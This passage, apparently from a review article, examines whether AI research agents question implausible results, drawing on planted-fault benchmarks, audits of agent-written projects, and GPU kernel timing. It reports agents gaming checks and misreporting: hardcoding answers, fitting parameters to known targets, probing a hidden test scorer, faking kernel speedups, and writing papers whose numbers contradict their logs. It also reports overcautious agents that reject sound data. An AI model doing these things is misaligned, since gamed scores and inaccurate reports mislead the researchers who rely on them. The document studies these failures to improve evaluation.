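The comparison doesn't show that the agents got worse. In the control, a model answers a yes-or-no question about one statement, while in the project it chooses one of three actions, and a repeat uses up a turn. An agent that doubts a result might prefer to test the idea from another angle, or might give the result little weight in its conclusion. Cui's measure would count both as misses.

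The 50% score is also hard to interpret as chance. Cui describes the control as a set of false results. If it contained nothing else, a model that called every statement invalid would score 100%, and a score of 50% would mean only that the model rejected half of the statements. To tell whether it was guessing, we would also need to know how often it rejects valid statements.

An agent can miss most false results and still be much better than chance at telling them from valid ones. The agent in the earlier example had a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it caught 30 false results and rejected 45 valid ones. Tossing a coin for each of the same 1,000 results would catch about 50 false ones but also reject about 450 valid ones. The agent catches fewer false results than the coin because it needs stronger evidence before it rejects a result. The same may have been true of the agents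 in *InquiTree*, since they rarely repeated valid studies.

The growing number of repeats also doesn't show that the agent is becoming more cautious, because repeats increase when more results are false. With the same two rates, 30% for false results and 5% for the others, the agent would repeat 5% of studies in a project with no false results. If 30% of results were false, it would repeat 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5%, or 12.5%, which is an increase of 150% with no change in the agent's behaviour.

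Still, a hit rate below 50% means that agents accepted more than half of the false results, even though the menu included a recommendation to repeat a run "if the outcomes deviate from your expectations or appear unreliable". Ordinary research agents don't get that prompt after every run, so their hit rate on similar results could well be lower.

However, this was a hard test. The agents had no code, logs or raw data to inspect, so they could judge a result only by what they knew about neuroscience and what they had read earlier in the project. Cui also made the false results believable on purpose. A sound experiment could find that ketamine left the neurons unchanged, for example, and a neuroscientist who had not read the paper might accept that result. Accepting it is more forgivable than accepting a score of 99% on a hard task.

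### False alarms on sound data

Agents that can open the files have more evidence to work with. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave agents real, public life-science datasets, some with planted defects. The agents wrote and ran Python code in a closed environment with no network access. Each sound dataset and its defective versions came with the same instructions, so the instructions couldn't reveal the defect.

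In 79 of the benchmark's 203 tasks, the agent prepares data for analysis. In another 102 it carries out an analysis, and in the other 22 it proposes a hypothesis. One data defect is a genome build mismatch, where a file gives genome positions according to a different version of the reference map. Another is ambient RNA, loose genetic material that gets into the measurements of cells it didn't come from. An agent earns some credit for noticing a defect and more for diagnosing it and dealing with it properly. When the data is sound, the agent earns full credit only for accepting it.

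Eight of the data-preparation tasks were controls with clean data. Across eight models, the agents correctly accepted the data in only 19 of 64 evaluations (29.7%). Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight clean datasets, while GPT-6 Astra accepted one. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they are not hit rates or acceptance rates.

| Model | Handling of planted defects | Judgement of clean data |
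|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 25 |

Astra was the best model at handling defects and the second worst at judging clean data. Part of its success may come from treating nearly all data as suspect. This does little harm to its benchmark score because clean controls make up only about a tenth of the data-preparation tasks, and Astra had the highest overall score at that level. In a laboratory where most files are sound, the same habit would waste a lot of time. GPT-4.1, a much older model, did badly on both defective and clean data, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the differences between models.

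Eight clean datasets per model are too few for a firm ranking. Even the gap between five acceptances and one has a p-value of about 0.12 on Fisher's exact test. The average score on clean data was about 51, much higher than the acceptance rate, so some of the other 45 evaluations must have earned partial credit and were not flat rejections. Real datasets usually have small flaws, so some agents may have complained about flaws that nobody planted.

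Even with these caveats, the agents in *DISCERN* seem much quicker to raise an alarm than those in Cui's projects, which mostly left valid results alone. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and material. Raising an alarm also took more effort in Cui's simulated projects, where the agent had to use a turn to repeat the study, than in *DISCERN*'s data-preparation tasks, where it had to judge the data anyway and could add a warning in one sentence. A model's false-alarm rate in one of these settings is probably a poor predictor of its rate in the other.

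### Problems that agents notice and then set aside

The analysis tasks in *DISCERN* test whether noticing a problem changes an agent's conclusions, using faults that produce no error message. In one task, the agent has to find the regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad stretches, but the software's default setting looks for narrow peaks. The program returns a list that looks complete, but it splits the broad regions into fragments and underestimates their total area.

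Agents earned full credit for recognising the problem in 425 evaluations of this kind. In 126 of them (29.6%), they earned only half the credit for reflecting it in their conclusion. The share ranged from 19.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fei and colleagues report a far higher figure, 82.5%, for agents that see a critical flaw and leave their conclusion unrevised, but it measures a more serious failure over whole projects.

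Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found the same behaviour when they removed the evidence that a question depends on. They started with 193 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. A simple statistic from the data could settle only 22 of them. They dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the official answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

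They then made several versions of each dataset. A null edit shuffles the rows and renames identifiers but leaves the evidence intact. A withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. A reversal changes the data so that they support a different option. They had chosen the statistic for each question in advance, and they recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also cleaned the files' metadata, because during development one agent had inferred an edit from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

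The agents were Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5), Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra) and the biology agent Biomni (with Sonnet 5). Each ran in a fresh environment without web access. The agent had to give an answer, its confidence and whether the data supported the answer, so it was prompted to report doubts.

After null edits, the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as in two runs on unchanged data. After a withdrawal, they reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the original answer anyway.

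One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a sample of human tendon, and the answer is PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". All 16 runs on this question chose PECAM1 after the deletion. Only the three Haiku runs reported that the data were insufficient to determine the answer, while the other 13 claimed that the data partly supported their choice.

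The question format partly explains this. An agent that has to choose one of four genes may reasonably pick the one it knows to be right, and the agents could also rule out the other three from the data. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude Code agents gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was withdrawn, and their accuracy on intact data didn't change. But the format doesn't explain why the agents failed to report the missing evidence in 65% of runs, because they had a separate place to report it.

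### When the data contradict what the agent knows

Reversing the evidence gives the agent a result that may be implausible in this report's sense. In the tendon data, Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a gene associated with muscle stem cells. In the altered file, PAX7 appears to mark the lining of blood vessels. A biologist who saw this would suspect mislabelled columns before believing it was a discovery.

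Across the 18 questions, the Claude agents followed the reversed evidence, which Zhang and Li treat as the correct response, in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The paper's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a right answer only if the agent also follows the reversed evidence and, when the evidence is withdrawn, changes its answer or reports the lack of evidence. The Claude agents scored 95% on ordinary accuracy but 41% on this measure. They could also answer 83% of the questions without any data.

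This measure is better suited to testing whether agents use the data they get than whether they question false results. An agent that wrote "these two genes appear to be swapped, so I am keeping PECAM1" would fail, although a careful researcher might do the same. An agent that announced PAX7 as the marker without comment would pass this part despite accepting an absurd result. So neither the 61% nor the 30% measures how often agents noticed false results.

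Whether an agent mentions the conflict is a better sign of questioning than which answer it chooses. Some agents said that the labels looked wrong, but in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The agents' own ratings suggest that they had noticed something, since they rated the data as fully supporting the answer in only 13% of such runs, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

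Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but their knowledge of the genes had been competing with it. But an agent also needs that knowledge to spot a false result, since without the gene names even a biologist would see nothing strange in the swapped data.

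In the hypothesis tasks in *DISCERN*, the agent first states what it expects, then receives a file of evidence that contradicts the expectation. Some of the contradictions are real findings. In others, the experimenters have altered a well-known relationship and recalculated the statistics to match. Kimi K3 accepted the evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra always declined to propose one. Always declining would keep an agent from building on a false result, but also from following up any real surprise. Neither rate shows that the model could tell the altered findings from the real ones, and the file itself may have offered little help because the altered evidence was internally consistent.

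### Faults that nobody asks the agent to look for

Cui's menu lists repeating a study as an option, and Zhang and Li ask whether the data support the answer. Ordinary research requests don't include such reminders to check. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested agents without one, using data the agents found themselves.

The team altered existing datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. The original hiring data ended in 2021, for example, so they added rows from invented later studies in which the gap between majority and minority applicants was growing. A second version showed the gap shrinking. They gave each dataset a misleading description and placed it on a data-sharing site, in a private repository that looked public to the agent. One member of the team altered the data, while another wrote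 the research requests without mentioning any dataset.

Codex (running GPT-5.5), Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) each ran five times on every combination of five topics, two versions of the false data and three wordings of the request, for a total of 450 runs. The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84.22% of all runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the final report supported the false conclusion without any caveat. The agents flagged the manipulation in 27 runs (6%).

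That 6% includes runs in which the agent never retrieved the altered data and so could not have noticed it. If all 27 detections came from the 379 runs with the altered data, the rate among those runs was still only about 7%. A longer request that told the agent to look for bias and methodological pitfalls led to fewer false conclusions but did not improve detection.

When agents had both the original dataset and the altered copy, they sometimes criticised the methods behind the original and accepted the copy. On the topic of AI use and motivation, their criticism may have come partly from the false description, which the experimenters had written to discredit the original.

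These results concern outside data that an adversary had made to look trustworthy. An agent that trusts someone else's dataset might still be suspicious of a 99% score from its own code. The faults also varied in how visible they were, since invented studies that continue a trend may not contain any number that looks wrong by itself.

In a second set of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues changed the instructions. Telling the agent to act as a rigorous, critical scientist brought detection to 30.67%. Adding an audit of where the data came from brought it to 77.33%, and none of the reports then supported the false conclusion without a caveat. The audit included comparing the dataset with related ones and searching for statistical anomalies, such as impossible values or a suspiciously even distribution. These two checks were the best predictors of a high-risk rating. So the agents could often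 find the manipulation when told to look for it. The detection rates alone don't show how many sound datasets the same audit would reject, which matters given the false alarms in *DISCERN*.

Agents handle a fault much better when it produces a visible sign of failure. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five combinations of model and scaffold, all of them general-purpose agents rather than research agents, using a program that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. The agents passed an average of 9.2 tests out of 10 when the fault affected how the tool ran, and 4.8 out of 10 when it affected the quality of the data. A broken tool usually gives the agent some sign of failure, whereas bad data can look like a normal reply. Implausible experimental results are usually closer to bad data than to a broken tool.

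### Faults in the agent's own pipeline

The most direct test would be to plant a bug or data leak in an agent's own training code, ask it to run an ordinary experiment, and record whether it questions the score unprompted. Such tests seem to be rare. The closest ones come from computational materials science, where experimenters plant the fault in the output of a program the agent uses or in a finished study it has to audit.

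Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, built an agent called DREAMS that searches for porous crystals with useful properties, such as absorbing carbon dioxide from flue gas. It collects crystal structures from databases and runs programs called validators to reject the faulty ones. The team altered some batches of validator results without triggering an error message and left others unchanged. The agent had to work out which batches needed attention.

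DREAMS reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92, which could mean a hit rate of 92% with a false-alarm rate of 8%, or a hit rate of 84% with no false alarms. A simpler agent that had the same tools and decided for itself what to check reached 0.82. A baseline that used only a language model missed almost all the faults, and a set of fixed rules reran the validators on many batches that were fine. All the model-based versions in this comparison used Claude Opus 4.6, and DREAMS did about as well with two other models.

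The simpler agent mostly failed on batches where the faulty files were hidden among structures that the validators had accepted. An accepted structure, like an ordinary score, gives an agent no obvious reason to look again. DREAMS has a procedure that may help. Before each stage, it records the expected range for figures such as the pass rate and the error rate. Afterwards, it compares the actual figures with that range and tries to explain any difference.

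Both agents did far better than the 6% in the altered-dataset study, but their task was much easier. The faults were in a narrow, repetitive process with known tools, and the agent could resolve a doubt by rerunning a validator. The simpler agent's 0.82 comes closest to measuring unprompted questioning, but its task was validating crystal structures, which is much closer to looking for faults than training a model and reporting its accuracy is.

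*MatHarness* (2026) describes another agent for materials research and reports a smaller test with eight cases to audit. The agent accepted all four valid cases, while a language model that answered in a single turn without tools accepted two. Adding what the developers call a mental model raised the number of planted flaws the agent caught from 10 to 15 out of 16. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain with only four valid cases, since an agent that wrongly rejected one valid case in five would still accept all four about 41% of the time.

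A leak would be easy to plant in training code. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), one arose by accident when a coding model could read the correct solutions in a project's version history, which raised the model's score from 31.04 to 48.80. An experimenter could create the same leak in half of the runs and leave the other half clean, without telling the agent that anything might be wrong. The trajectories would show whether the agent noticed the jump, looked for a cause and corrected the score. The clean runs would also show how often it investigated a problem that didn't exist.

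None of the studies above focuses on obvious anomalies in charts, such as a learning curve that reaches perfect accuracy in its first step, so how agents react to them also remains an open question. Testing this would usefully complement Cui's test, because anyone who has trained a model would find such a curve suspicious, whereas rejecting a false result about ketamine takes specialist knowledge.

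## Do agents question near-perfect scores in their own projects?

Tests with planted faults measure whether an agent catches those faults in a task someone else designed. In its own project, an agent picks the method, often makes the data, and can make mistakes no experimenter anticipated. Several teams have therefore collected the full records of such projects and searched them for results the agent should have doubted. Without planted faults, they can't calculate the share of faults an agent catches, but they can see how it responds to a suspiciously good score that arose on its own.

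### An audit of 800 projects

The 800 trajectories that Fei and colleagues examined come from their benchmark, AutoResearchEval. They screened 5,878 published papers to produce its 100 tasks. The agent learns what researchers already believed and what they couldn't explain, but not how the paper resolved the question. In 70 tasks it can investigate however it likes, and the other 30 set a numerical target, such as the best published score. Each run could last up to four hours. The standard instructions encouraged doubt more than most research requests do, telling the agent to inspect its output at each step, name at least one alternative explanation for its result, and reread its report as a sceptical reviewer would.

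Experts read complete trajectories, wrote down the failures they saw and sorted them into 45 patterns. A judge agent running Claude Opus 5 then reviewed all 800 trajectories. It had each project's code, logs, data and report, and it could rerun calculations and look up the sealed answer where a task had one. It first listed faults without seeing the 45 patterns, and a later pass matched each fault to one pattern or to none.

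Three experts also labelled 50 of the trajectories. The judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in a single call. The experts had flagged about 85% of the patterns that the judge flagged, and the judge found 81% of all the patterns the experts flagged.

Four of the patterns are relevant to whether agents question their results. "Established" means the judge's analysis treated the failure as certain, and "partial" means it raised the failure with qualifications.

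| Pattern | Definition | Established | Partial | Range across models (established) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent scepticism | "Uncritically accepting tool outputs, intermediate code results, and environmental feedback" | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24–49% |
| Artefacts reported as findings | "Misinterpreting system bugs, code anomalies, or statistical noise as major scientific breakthroughs" | 52.4% | 7.8% | 45–64% |
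| Circular validation | "Evaluating a model on its own synthetic outputs or relying on unintended shortcuts" | 69.0% | 2.0% | 64–74% |
| Right for the wrong reason | Hitting the target because of an unnoticed bug, leak or stroke of luck | 43.8% | 8.9% | 26–53% |

These are shares of all 800 trajectories, not of the implausible results that agents encountered, and one trajectory can show several patterns. The judge found at least one clear case of uncritical acceptance in 315 projects (39.4%), and a long project offers many chances for one. If an agent produces 50 intermediate results per project and accepts 1 in 100 of them uncritically, then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of its projects will contain at least one lapse. The rate would also be 39.4% if agents met a single absurd number in each of 315 projects, met none in the rest, and accepted every one. The published rate therefore doesn't distinguish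 agents that rarely accept a result uncritically from agents that accept every absurd result they meet.

Fei and colleagues also consider the scepticism label less certain than most. Anyone can check whether a report contradicts a log file, but a judge has to infer from the agent's reasoning whether it accepted a number too readily. The partial cases are consistent with this, since the judgement was uncertain for absent scepticism in a quarter of the trajectories and for circular validation in only 2%.

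The judge's method may have raised all four rates. Its instructions asked for 25 to 40 separate faults in most projects. A checking program rejected analyses that listed too few, and a second attempt had to list at least five more than the first. This quota probably led the judge to include doubtful faults that it would otherwise have left out. On average, it found 16 of the 45 patterns in each trajectory. The experts' agreement with the judge doesn't rule this out, because they used the same rubric. The judge could also see the right answer, which makes an agent's mistake look more obvious. The rates are probably more useful for comparing patterns than for measuring how often agents fail.

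GPT-5 mini tied for the highest rate of absent scepticism, at 49%, but had by far the lowest rate of being right for the wrong reason, at 26%. Only runs that reach the target can be right for the wrong reason, so a weaker model may have a lower rate because it reaches the target less often, even if its methods are no sounder.

### Numbers that contradict what the agent has just read

An agent can question a result only if it has some idea of what to expect. In some of the published cases, the agent's own notes included the expected value.

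Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated free zinc levels inside cells. Its report gave the normal level as roughly 10 to 100 picomolar, but the normal cell in its simulation had only 0.46 picomolar. The simulated cancer cells reached up to 602 picomolar, so the agent reported a 1,300-fold increase. A baseline in the cited range would have given an increase of between 6-fold and 60-fold. The agent could have found the problem by dividing two numbers in its own files.

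Fei and colleagues illustrate a lack of scepticism with a case about batteries. A published method uses a battery's voltage to detect how it has aged, including how much working material one electrode has lost. MiniMax M3 built a model of this and calculated that the electrode would have to lose 122% of its material before the method could detect anything, so the method would miss even a total loss. The agent called this a "critical finding" that contradicted the paper, and offered a physical explanation for it.

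The judge traced the result to a unit error that made the signal ten times too small. If the error affected nothing else, the true detection limit would be about 12%, which is unremarkable. The agent noticed that its result disagreed with the literature, but it never seems to have considered that the cause might be a bug in the code it had written that day rather than a mistake in a published and working method.

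*Plausible but Wrong* evaluates CMBAgent, a research agent, on eighteen astrophysics tasks and reports a similar failure. In its longer, more independent mode, the agent often failed stress tests without any error message. It produced physically inconsistent posteriors (estimates of how probable each value of a quantity is, given the data) and did not diagnose the problem itself.

### Perfect scores on home-made data

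An agent that makes its own data can easily get a very high score because it can unintentionally build the answer into the data. Fei and colleagues excluded papers whose data were not public, so agents could often have used real data, but they made data up in many of the published cases.

The clearest example of circular validation is a perfect score that GLM-5.2 got by building the answer into its program, although the data came with the task. The agent had to learn how a chaotic system called Lorenz-96 changes over time, using noisy and incomplete measurements. The published error to beat was 0.21, and GLM-5.2 achieved exactly 0. Nobody can learn a chaotic system perfectly from noisy measurements. The agent's program instead contained the standard equations that had produced the test data, used the same time step, and started from the exact initial values. The agent estimated one constant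 from the measurements as 8.004, but the program replaced the estimate with the textbook value of 8 whenever the two were reasonably close.

The judge ruled the result invalid, but the agent's notes defended the procedure as ordinary model identification. It's hard to call this a missed error, since the agent typed in the constant itself. Yet nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. It seems to have treated an error of zero as a success to justify, when it should have asked whether the program had done the task.

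MiniMax M3 made a subtler mistake with pulse-shaped signals. It was following up a paper on sorting noisy waveforms into classes, and it generated its own waveforms from the formula

$$V(t) = A\left(e^{-t/\tau_2} - e^{-t/\tau_1}\right)$$

where *A* sets the height of the pulse and the two values of τ set how quickly it rises and falls. Each class had its own ranges for *A* and τ. The agent added noise and trained a neural network to name the class, which it did with 40% accuracy. The agent then fitted the same formula to every noisy waveform and gave the network the smooth fitted curve instead. Accuracy rose to 68.8%.

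The paper had reported a gain of exactly 28.8 points from this step and an overall accuracy of about 90%. The agent's full procedure also reached about 90%, and the agent took the match as validation. It concluded that the form of the input matters most.

The gain came from how the agent made the data. The classes differed only in *A* and τ, which fitting the formula recovers. So the fitting step removed the noise and gave the network the quantities that defined the classes. Fei and colleagues describe this as a leak that puts the label back into the input.

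That description is slightly too strong. The fit doesn't use the labels, and the 68.8% accuracy shows that it didn't fully recover them. The bigger problem is that the formula was guaranteed to be right for these waveforms. Real pulses follow it only roughly, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method would help with them. Shuffling the labels wouldn't have revealed this, just as it doesn't reveal most leaks in the data. A better check is to generate pulses from a different formula, keep fitting the old one, and measure how much of the gain remains.

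The exact match was also suspicious. If the agent tested on 1,000 waveforms and the true gain was 28.8 points, the measured gain would have a standard error of around 2 points, so even a perfectly faithful replication would produce 28.8 only about 2% of the time. Matching the published figure to the nearest tenth of a point, on data the agent had invented, is a reason to check whether that figure influenced the result. For instance, an agent that knows the figure can adjust its settings until it reproduces it. Nothing in the published case shows that MiniMax M3 did this, but it would have been worth ruling out.

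DeepSeek V4 Pro openly did something of this kind while studying why four related compounds decompose at different temperatures. It already knew the temperatures, so it wrote them into its program as the target and let an optimiser adjust six parameters until the model reproduced them. The model matched all four to within about 0.1 °C, and the agent reported the result as a mechanism it had discovered. With six adjustable parameters and only four temperatures to match, close agreement was almost inevitable. An automated grader still scored the conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the original paper, so an agent that relied on that grade would have had no reason to doubt the result.

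In another project, DeepSeek V4 Pro simulated sensor signals to test how well a program could detect slipping. Its first version gave 100% accuracy, but the agent did not keep that result. A later version had much weaker slips and a lot of noise. No model scored above 85% on it, and the agent announced that it had refuted the hypothesis. In its report, the agent called it plausible that the simulated data were harder than real data, then dismissed this with arguments that didn't address the point. Although an agent may have good reasons to make a trivial test harder, both scores depended on a difficulty the agent had chosen, so neither could show how well the method works on a real sensor.

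### Testing agents against a known ceiling

The judge in these cases had to decide whether a score was too good. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) removed most of the need for that judgement by giving agents a dataset with a ceiling on achievable scores. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a study from idea to finished paper.

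The experimenters invented a puzzle so that its answers could not be in any model's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. For example, the rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems got 20,000 items for training, 5,000 for validation (used to compare methods during development) and 10,000 for the final test. The experimenters then flipped 20% or 30% of the accept/reject labels, either in the validation and test sets only or in all three sets. Even a system that worked out the hidden rule could therefore score only about 80% or 70%.

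The experimenters also told the systems that this ceiling was the best score so far. This made the test of honesty demanding, because a system that tried to beat the record could succeed only by using the test labels in some way.

Neither system looked at the test data during training. The published summary of a talk by Kasirzadeh (2025), *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, gives the impression that they did. The paper is more reliable on this point because it describes the experiment and states the result plainly.

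Both systems sometimes made up their own dataset, or used only part of the one provided, without mentioning it in the paper. This could produce a score above the 80% ceiling without any peeking. For example, a system that generated new puzzles and flipped none of the labels might legitimately score 95% on them. That score would be impossible on the dataset named in the paper, so an agent that compared it with the ceiling would have to ask which data it had used.

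A less obvious form of leakage came from the scaffolds. Each system runs many experiments and uses an internal reward to decide which ones to report. Luo and colleagues found that the reward had access to test results and favoured experiments with strong test scores even when their training or validation results were weak. A model normally does at least as well on its training examples as on new ones, so a high test score beside a low training score suggests luck or a fault. The systems selected experiments with this implausible pattern instead of flagging them. A more careful model would not necessarily fix this, because the selection happens in the software around it.

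A reader of the finished paper would rarely notice the faults that Luo and colleagues studied. The researchers asked a language model to judge whether projects contained these faults, and it was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% with the logs and code as well.

### When leakage raises the score

The systems in that experiment avoided the test labels, but other agents haven't. Fei and colleagues group overfitting to the grader, leaking test data and picking out favourable results under one pattern, which the judge found in 81 of the 800 trajectories (10.1%). The rate ranged from 2% to 17% depending on the model. The overall rate may understate the risk on tasks with a numerical score, because only 30 of the 100 tasks had a numerical target. If all 81 cases came from the 240 runs of those tasks, the rate there would be 34%.

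In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 was building a detector for attacks on computer networks. It trained its models properly, but it also had to choose a threshold, the output value that separates attacks from normal traffic. The agent wrote a program that submitted one threshold after another to the scoring service, 128 submissions according to the log, and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test. For one dataset, the chosen threshold was 0.99992. Such an extreme value suggests that the search had found a quirk of that test set, but the agent adopted it without testing it on any other data.

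In *LeakBench* (2026), an audit of agents that build medical prediction models from hospital records, the agents with the best apparent scores were the ones that failed. The usual fault is leakage, which here means using information that doctors wouldn't have at the time of the prediction. On a database of 430,731 hospital admissions, agents chose length of stay, late laboratory tests and later procedures as inputs.

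One would expect this from an agent that keeps whatever scores best. A leaked feature predicts the outcome well, so a search for predictive features will find it. In one comparison, two versions with different objectives but the same features, data split and stopping rule both picked every leaking feature in all ten seeds. Four locally run models also leaked, whether or not their instructions stressed accuracy. They passed between 67% and 83% of the individual checks in the audit but missed the decisive one.

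The inflated scores weren't near-perfect, however. *LeakBench* measures performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and close to the share of positive cases for one that guesses at random. In one comparison, leakage doubled the AUPRC from 0.14 to 0.28, but 0.28 doesn't look suspicious by itself. To catch this leak, an agent would have needed either a good estimate of what a model can achieve without leakage or the habit of checking when each column became available.

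### What 135 agent-written papers show

The audits so far mostly cover models that newer ones have overtaken, but *Into the Unknown* includes several of the strongest agents of 2026. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers and stated what each study would have to do to be acceptable. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every study, for a total of 135 papers. The agents had no time limit, and for six of the studies they had eight powerful graphics processors.

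Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 that passed, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. A paper fails if it misses a single item, but 104 would still have failed if papers had needed to pass only 90% of the items.

The most common failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent hadn't completed (68). These are mostly failures to report the work accurately, so the 114 cases don't show how often agents believed an absurd score. The category closest to a leak is the use of held-out data during development, which affected 23 papers, or 17%.

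Stronger agents have improved much more in one respect than in the other. The table compares the three agents that passed at least once with the six that never passed.

| Fault | Three strongest agents (45 papers) | Other six agents (90 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers contradict the evidence | 8 (18%) | 77 (86%) |
| Held-out data used in development | 5 (11%) | 18 (20%) |

The stronger agents contradicted their own records far less often. They also used held-out data less often, but that difference was smaller and, with only five cases, could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra never reported a number that contradicted its evidence, but one of its four failing papers had used held-out data. This may be because an agent can catch a misreported number by checking a log file, but to catch a leak it has to doubt a number that the log confirms.

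GPT-6 Astra graded the benchmark and also scored highest on it. Each verdict needed a majority of four gradings, which reduces random error but would not remove a consistent bias. If Astra tends to miss the same faults when grading as it does when doing research, its own papers would look better than they are.

Researchers also read 64 trajectories by hand and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58 of them, or 91%. The label covers agents that accepted a result despite evidence against it and agents that ran a narrow check but treated it as a broad one. The figure supports the general picture that agents are too easily satisfied, but it doesn't show how many of the 58 ignored a suspicious number.

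### Agents that do question their results

A clear case of an agent finding a leak in its own work, fixing it and reporting the lower score would be valuable evidence, but few seem to have been published, partly because of which cases auditors choose to report. Fei and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate 45 kinds of failure, so an agent that quietly fixed a leak was unlikely to be included. Even so, a few of their cases contain good examples of doubt.

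Qwen3.7-Max simulated different ways of dividing archive work between people and AI. It then realised that its measure would favour the AI-only arrangement almost automatically, because the simulated AI worked 8.5 times faster. The agent designed a better measure that took quality into account, but the new simulation ran too slowly. When the run ended, the agent was still trying to simplify the program and had saved no results.

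The project scored zero, while the waveform project, where the agent accepted a false result, scored 0.63. Two projects on different tasks can't establish a rule, and Qwen3.7-Max could have guarded against a zero by saving its early result, as instructed. But the comparison shows how a grader that mainly assesses the finished answer can reward an agent for not questioning a good result.

In a project on heart ultrasound, Claude Sonnet 5 questioned both a slow and a fast measurement of training time. It first measured 14.67 seconds per step. Instead of abandoning the method, it recognised that the graphics processor was still preparing its programs, measured again, and got 0.10 seconds. It distrusted that number too, because it had used artificial data. A third measurement on real data gave 0.22 seconds, and the agent planned around that. But it ended its session while the model was still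 training and delivered nothing.

So at least one model can doubt a number that favors it. But the agent could remeasure the timing quickly, and it needed a reliable answer to continue. A leak gives an agent no such reason to check, because the project can continue just as well with the false score as with the true one.

In published accounts of AI finding leaks, a separate agent often does the checking. Scientists working with *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a research system that keeps linked records of its experiments, used audit agents to prevent test-set leakage and detect downloads that broke the rules. Because such auditors don't produce the scores they check, their success shows that a language model can recognise a leak in a research project, but not that the agent running the project would have looked for one.

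## Do agents question speedups the hardware cannot deliver?

An agent needs some idea of how hard a task is before it can doubt a score of 99%. A speedup is easier to check, because a processor can move only so much data and do only so much arithmetic per second. An agent that knows these limits can work out the shortest time any program could take and compare it with the time it measured.

Much of the evidence comes from agents that write kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The agent usually starts with a working version in PyTorch, a neural network library. It writes a replacement, checks that both versions give the same output, and times them. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time, so a drop from 0.80 ms to 0.40 ms is a 2x speedup.

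### How the measurement goes wrong

The CPU puts kernels in a queue for the GPU and carries on without waiting for the results. A timer that stops once the kernel is queued measures only the queueing time. If queueing takes 0.005 ms and the kernel takes 5 ms, the kernel will look 1,000 times faster than it is. To time the kernel correctly, the program has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer.

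Timers on the GPU itself can go wrong in a similar way. A GPU can have several queues of work, called streams, and a timer may cover only one. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that agents ran work in streams that the timer missed. In one case, the software recorded a sequence of GPU commands to replay later, but the recording left out the kernel. The kernel ran once and put the right answer in memory, and the timed replays then did nothing. Lin and colleagues class this as an exploit, though a programmer could easily do it by accident.

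Benchmarks time a kernel many times to average out noise, which makes another kind of false speedup possible. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a kernel for one type of neural-network layer. The benchmark kept its inputs at the same memory addresses in every repetition. The kernel saved its first output and returned the copy whenever it received the same address again. The copy passed the correctness check, and the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. Saved results can be useful in real software, so the team now makes agents report the time with and without them.

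A kernel can also skip the work entirely. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems. The reference program multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest value in each row, and then subtracts the row's mean. Since each row has one value by then, the result is always zero. Agents often found that they could write zeros and skip the multiplication. Comparing outputs can't expose this, because zero is the right answer. Hari and colleagues accept that one could call this a valid optimisation, but they dropped the problem from their tests.

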